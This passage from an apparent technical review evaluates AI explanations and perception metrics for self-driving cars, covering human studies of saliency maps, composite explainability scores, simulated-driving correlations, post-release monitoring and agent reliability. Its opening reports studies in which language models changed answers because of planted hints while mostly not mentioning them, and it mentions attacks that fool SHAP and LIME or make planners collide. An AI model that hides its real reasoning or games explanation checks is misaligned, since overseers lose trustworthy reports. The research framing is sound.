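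Language models that state their reasoning in words can be tested with planted reasons too. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to exam questions, such as a note that a professor favours answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and counted how often a model systematically gave contradictory answers with plausible reasoning for each. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.04%. The same model looks mostly unfaithful on one test and almost perfect on the other because the tests measure different failures. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are better evidence about the tests than about current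 systems.

### Whether high scores help people

Even a valid faithfulness score would matter to a driver or an assessor only if better explanations led to better decisions, and the evidence that they do is weak.

Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge a classifier's answers with different kinds of help. Saliency maps were no more useful than similar pictures from the training data. When telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people performed.

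Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 people try to predict a model's outputs. Saliency maps helped in two of three tasks, including one where the classifier relied on the image background, the kind of fault that worries an assessor. But faithfulness scores were again poor predictors of which maps would help.

People who are better at predicting a model's outputs are not necessarily better at catching its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people a model that estimated apartment prices. Those who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its estimates better but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Better predictions, though they seem the most direct evidence of understanding, are therefore not enough to show that a driver will know when to override the car.

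Experts also struggle to find faults in models using explanations. In a 2020 study by Adebayo, Muelly and others, 54 participants failed to identify defective models from saliency maps and relied mainly on the models' outputs. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists poorly understood explanation tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults.

All these studies used images or prices on a screen, and none tested drivers in a car that had just braked. Most of the saliency maps came from methods that are now several years old. Better explanations may help people more, but a developer who claims they do should have to show it in tests with people, because the automatic scores have been poor predictors of whether explanations help.

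### What researchers agree is missing

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a spring 2025 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers on AI and human-computer interaction discussed how to evaluate explanations. One participant had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties of a good explanation, many of which overlapped or were the same property under different names. Others pointed out that many researchers never test their explanations with people and that few repeat earlier studies.

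The participants wanted studies to measure what people understand as well as what they believe they understand, because someone who wrongly feels well informed may rely on a system too much. They also wanted the choice of measure to depend on the use. For an audit, they considered fidelity, stability, the auditor's actual understanding and the range of cases covered to be among the most important measures, and the joint performance of person and machine to be irrelevant. For a nurse deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, joint performance is the most important measure.

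The researchers' design for the nurses' task could be adapted to other systems. Each nurse chooses among ten patients, then sees the AI's ranking and chooses again. Some nurses also see an explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, so the researchers can count how often nurses follow good advice, follow bad advice and reject good advice. In another design, medical experts correct a model on 20 images, 3 of which it gets wrong. With so few errors, researchers would learn very little from one expert, so the study would need many experts, who are expensive.

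The participants recommended checking an explanation's fidelity before showing it to users, but acknowledged that fidelity is hard to define. They didn't all agree that an explanation has to be faithful. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. Such an argument might satisfy a person who wants to know whether a loan decision was justified, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know whether the detector relies on zebra stripes.

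### A single score for explainability

Some researchers nevertheless want to condense explainability into one number. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a recent example for systems in operation. Each decision gets a quality score:

Q = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the variation in a prediction that SHAP's top eight features account for. Agreement is how closely the rankings from SHAP and LIME match. Stability is how little the explanations for similar decisions change from week to week. A decision counts as unexplained if Q stays below 0.75 for every available explanation method. The share of unexplained decisions is the system's "explainability debt".

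None of the three parts directly tests whether an explanation is true. A model of the kind Slack and colleagues built could score well on all three if SHAP and LIME both kept naming the same harmless feature. Pathak cites that attack and leaves protection against it to future work. The weights also let a high score on one part offset a low score on another. A decision with perfect coverage and stability passes with an agreement of only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

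The case study is a fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Pathak reports that the debt rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year, and that a trend line predicted six months ahead that it would cross the limit of 0.25. The published figures don't support the forecast. The debt was still below the limit at 0.23, and it rose by an average of 0.0024 per week, not the reported 0.008. At 0.008 per week, it would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit in week 36, not week 50 as forecast.

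Another of Pathak's figures is impossible as stated. Pathak attributes 0.18 of a share of all decisions to transactions above $10,000, but these made up 12% of the volume and so could add at most 0.12. The weekly samples deliberately overrepresented large transactions, and the error might come from not correcting for this. Pathak also planned monthly checks of whether experts accepted the explanations, but gives no results. Pathak overstates the urgency too, by treating the AI Act's transparency duties as in force from August 2026 although the EU had already postponed them.

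The plan to track explanations over time and report high-risk decisions separately is sensible, but it doesn't require a composite score. A developer could publish coverage, agreement and stability as three numbers, each with its own threshold, so that readers could see which one was poor.

### A criterion that a developer could defend

A defensible criterion would name a person and a decision, and test whether the explanation improves that decision. For assessors of the pedestrian detector, it might look like this:

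| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and decision | An assessor decides whether a detector relies on a shortcut |
| Material | 14 versions of the detector, each with a different planted shortcut, and 14 without |
| Check on the material | The developer measures misses with and without each shortcut present |
| Comparison | Other assessors get the same images and outputs, but no saliency maps |
| Threshold | Assessors with maps flag all 14 faulty versions and none of the sound ones, and do better than those without maps |
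| Confidence | 95% that they would flag at least 80% of such faults, and at most 20% of sound versions |

The number 14 comes from the calculation for tests without a failure. If assessors caught only 80% of faults, they would catch 14 in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The assessors mustn't know which shortcuts to expect, because maps are least useful for faults that nobody suspects. The comparison group matters just as much, because if its members also flag all 14, the maps have added nothing.

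The result would apply only to shortcuts similar to the planted ones, and 80% is a judgement that developers cannot derive from an injury budget. Training 28 detectors is also expensive, though a developer could save money by briefly retraining copies of one network instead of training each from scratch.

Automated scores can still help developers decide which explanation methods are worth testing with people. A developer can discard a method if its maps barely change when the model's weights are randomised, or if its deletion score is no better than that of a random order of pixels. Developers should fix the fill colour and other settings before anyone sees the results. Under the criteria suggested earlier for each stage of development, a method passed verification if it beat a random order. On this evidence, beating a random order should only qualify a method for a test with people.

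Explanations for the driver need a different test. For example, participants could watch the car brake 20 times, sometimes for no good reason, and decide after each stop whether to leave the system on. Only half the participants would get the car's explanations. The developer would count how often each group leaves the system on after a false alarm and how often it switches the system off after a justified stop.

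## Whether component scores predict safety in use

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images with one pedestrian each, half of them about 45 metres away and half about 12 metres away. One detector's only misses are 100 of the distant pedestrians, and another's are 100 of the near ones. Both have a recall of 90%, meaning they find 90% of the pedestrians.

If a car travels at speed v and reacts after t seconds, then to stop just short of a person at distance R it has to brake at

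a = v² / (2(R − vt))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this gives:

| Distance when the detector first reports the person | Braking needed at 50 km/h | Braking needed at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 2.4 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.7 m/s² | 17.8 m/s² |
| 12 m | 12.3 m/s² | Impossible |

A car can brake at about 10 m/s² at most. In a city, the short-sighted detector does little harm if it detects the person at least 30 metres away, while the far-sighted one could miss someone who steps out from behind a van. On a fast road, the short-sighted detector is also dangerous. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) similarly found that the same probability of perception failure reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections when driving was fast, and more at intersections when it was slow.

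The rest of the car can compensate for some of a component's errors. If the far-sighted detector reported a person at 45 metres and the tracker keeps a record of them, the car keeps braking even when the detector loses them at 12 metres. The earlier limit on misses per encounter accounts for this better than recall does, because it counts only pedestrians whom the component doesn't report in time for the car to stop.

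People may also change their behavior when a component improves. Suppose a new detector cuts misses from 0.4 to 0.2 per 1,000 encounters, but drivers then watch the road less, so the share of misses that lead to a collision rises from 1% to 3%. Collisions would rise from 4 to 6 per million encounters despite the better detector.

### Detection scores and simulated driving

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, ran one detector on camera images at several resolutions and passed its output to a controller that keeps going, slows down or brakes hard. On three sets of recorded drives, images 320 pixels wide led to the same action as images 960 pixels wide in 91.4% to 96.5% of frames. Agreement is easier because most frames require no braking. Sharper images didn't steadily improve braking. A score that combines missed and unnecessary braking was 61.4% at 640 pixels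 and 61.6% at full resolution, which has about eight times as many pixels.

The controller also braked a simulated car on 155 routes, each driven three times. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5% of drives at 320 pixels, 1.7% at 512 and 1.1% at 960. That is about 7, 8 and 5 collisions in 465 drives per resolution, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Other studies score the planned path instead of the detections. In an open-loop test, a program compares the plan with a recording, and the car never carries out the plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows its plan and other road users react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight driving systems that had taken both kinds of test. A combined open-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation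 was 0.83 for the score for progress along the route and only 0.45 for the score for avoiding at-fault collisions.

The last figure is sensitive to one very cautious system, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute its fifth place to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also write that the protocol used for these results reports slow driving separately, so this explanation may be wrong.

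The driving score is also a poor measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. Under the stricter protocol, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so a car that drives too slowly twice scores lower (0.49) than one that hits a pedestrian once (0.5).

*iPad* (2025) compared 20 training checkpoints of a planner and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. One possible reason is that the recorded road users in open-loop tests can't react to the car.

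In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, kept everything else constant and drove 36 routes with each.

| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score, which includes errors in position, size, direction and speed | 0.85 | 0.91 |
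| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Giving near objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. This is probably because the weighting favours cars that drive defensively and complete less of their route.

These are high correlations, and the scores took about four minutes to calculate, compared with three days for the driving test. But the 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and again at the end. A score can predict the outcome more easily across such a wide range of quality than among several good detectors. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner, and another planner might depend on different information. A correlation doesn't show how often any of the cars would crash, so the detector with the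 best score could still be unsafe.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by the hardest braking it would require, using an extended version of the formula above. It rates a phantom, an object that isn't there, by the average unnecessary braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. One phantom never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but it lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

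A comparison of three detection systems on two sets of recorded drives found that 65% to 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error. Rating the errors by how critical they were also changed how the systems compared. On one data set, the AB3DMOT system produced fewer detections of cars that weren't there than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172) but about 50% more unnecessary braking.

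A high rating doesn't establish that a missed car was dangerous. Kaul and colleagues' check for possible collisions ignores lanes, and roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical in one data set were outside the car's own path. The researchers therefore recommend using the ratings to find errors worth reviewing, not for certification.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, also account for how badly a collision would injure someone. They multiply this severity by the collision's urgency, which depends mainly on the time left before impact. In 159 simulated accident scenarios, the usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.974. The object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left until it was about to hit. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between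 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles. The errors came from a statistical model of a sensor, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores predict real accidents.

Planner-based metrics don't require weights chosen by hand. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) compares the path a planner chooses from the detector's output with the path it chooses from the true objects. People agreed with this metric significantly more often than with standard detection scores. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the result is difficult to interpret and may change drastically with a different planner. Schreier and colleagues found that changes in the planned path predicted collisions less well than average precision did, which supports some caution, although they tested a simpler measure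 of those changes.

Pham Cong and colleagues insert hypothetical objects at many positions and use the planner to find where one would change the car's action. They use the resulting map to decide which parts of an image to examine at high resolution, but a tester could also use it to decide which missed detections to count.

A planner that copes with typical perception errors may still fail on unusual ones. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), researchers adjusted their system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors per scenario. A search algorithm could still construct errors that made it collide. Even for typical errors, 100 samples without a collision only put an upper bound of 3% on the collision probability.

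### Indicators for the whole system

Measuring the whole car includes the effects of its planner, brakes and driver, but each common indicator has its own weakness.

| Indicator | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Collisions per hour or kilometre | Serious collisions are rare, as the driverless fleets show, and other people cause some of them |
| Near-miss rate | Dangerous encounters without a collision, per hour | It can fall while the car still hits people it never detects |
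| Time to collision | Distance to an object divided by the closing speed | The same time can require gentle or hard braking |
| Safe-distance violations | Share of driving time with less than a calculated minimum gap | The minimum depends on assumptions, and other cars cause violations by cutting in |
| Interventions | How often a human takes over, per 1,000 km | An inattentive human intervenes less |

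If T is the time to collision with a stationary object, the braking formula becomes

a = v / (2(T − t))

When the time to collision is 3 seconds, a car needs to brake at 2.6 m/s² if it is travelling at 50 km/h, but at 5.1 m/s² if it is travelling at 100 km/h. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but it would have almost no time to react if the car in front braked. Kaul and colleagues found that 32% of the missed objects that would require braking harder than 3 m/s² had a time to collision above 4 seconds.

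The minimum safe distance between two cars depends on how hard each is assumed to brake. Suppose both travel at 50 km/h and the rear car reacts in 0.3 seconds. If both brake equally hard, the minimum safe gap is 4.2 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 6 m/s², it is 8.2 metres. A gap of 6 metres is therefore acceptable under the first assumption but a violation under the second. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports the minimum distance to other road users in simulation, but does not treat a larger or smaller value as better.

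A company can reduce interventions by choosing easier roads or telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Engineers could make the count more informative by simulating what would have happened without each takeover and reporting how many takeovers prevented a collision.

### Monitoring after release

EASA's Issue 02 requires developers to prepare for continuous safety assessment before the system enters service. They must identify which data to record, then define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check whether the design assumptions still hold. The data should cover accidents and near misses, reveal trends that might erode safety margins, and let engineers find causes and trigger corrective action.

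The evaluation period matters as much as the threshold. Suppose 1,000 taxis have 50,000 pedestrian encounters a year, with a target of 0.4 misses per 1,000:

| | Monthly check | Yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses expected at the target rate | 1.7 | 20 |
| Misses that trigger an investigation | 6 | 31 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled | 12% | 94% |

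A monthly check probably won't show at first that a detector has become worse, while a yearly check could leave it on the road for a year. Both depend on someone finding the detector's misses, including those that caused no accident.

Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning of drift, a change in the conditions or data that a component encounters. One common measure is the population stability index. If eᵢ is the expected share of encounters in region i and aᵢ the actual share, then

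index = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Analysts often investigate when the index exceeds 0.1. The next table uses the hospital example and the earlier miss rates of 0.02% for people on foot by day, 0.1% at night and 5% for wheelchair users.

| Situation | Day | Night | Wheelchair | Index | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Winter | 65% | 34.9% | 0.1% | 0.115 | 0.53 |
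| Near a hospital | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.057 | 1.36 |

The index triggers an investigation in winter, when the detector still meets its limit of 0.9 misses per 1,000, but not near the hospital, where the miss rate has more than tripled. Like recall, a drift score doesn't measure consequences, so developers also need the recalculated miss rate in the last column. For the whole system, EASA suggests repeating the initial safety assessment with data from operation.

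Aviation has a procedure for acting on such findings. The manufacturer collects and investigates reports, and if a condition is unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive that requires action by a deadline. EASA's objectives for continuous assessment don't set a level of drift at which a component needs new approval. For the pedestrian detector, sensible triggers for new approval would be a retrained model, a new type of street, or a breached threshold that engineers trace to the detector. A new planner should also count, even if the detector stays the same, because the evidence linking the detector's score to safety was gathered with the old planner.

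### Reliability of AI agents

Developers of AI agents have a similar problem. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or database. Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes, which doesn't show whether its failures are predictable or harmful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four properties from safety-critical engineering and defines 12 metrics for them. The study tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times.

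| Property | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same when the agent repeats a task | Outcomes varied for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models handled faults and formats well, but rewording still hurt many |
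| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at recognising which tasks they had failed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severely | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of the first three properties, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide rare but severe harm.

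Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as the formula for consistent outcomes shows. If an agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ, its consistency is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks scores 1. An agent that has a 60% chance at every task scores 0.04, and its users can't tell in advance which tasks to give it. With only five runs per task, however, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

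The study is also limited because it connected the models to tools in only one way for each benchmark, used a language model to judge safety violations, and didn't test the stronger models released since. Rabanser and colleagues add that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet apply to agents, which have no agreed definition of failure, fixed mix of tasks or stated operating conditions.

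A pedestrian detector can have all three, so its developer can measure a failure rate directly and use the agent metrics as a supplement. Robustness and calibration apply with little change, as does severity if engineers measure it in injuries rather than rule violations. Engineers would have to redefine consistency, because a network normally gives the same output for the same image. They could measure how often the detector loses a pedestrian between neighbouring frames, but this would not reveal that a detector misses every wheelchair user in every frame.

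Yang and colleagues distinguish between requirements that carry over from digital AI unchanged, those that need reformulating for physical machines, and those that are new. They put monitoring, response time and recovery from failure in the second group, and physical safety in the third. A software agent can often recover from a database error by retrying, and Rabanser and colleagues count a successful retry as robustness. That measure of recovery doesn't suit a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at 12 metres, because the car has no time for another attempt.
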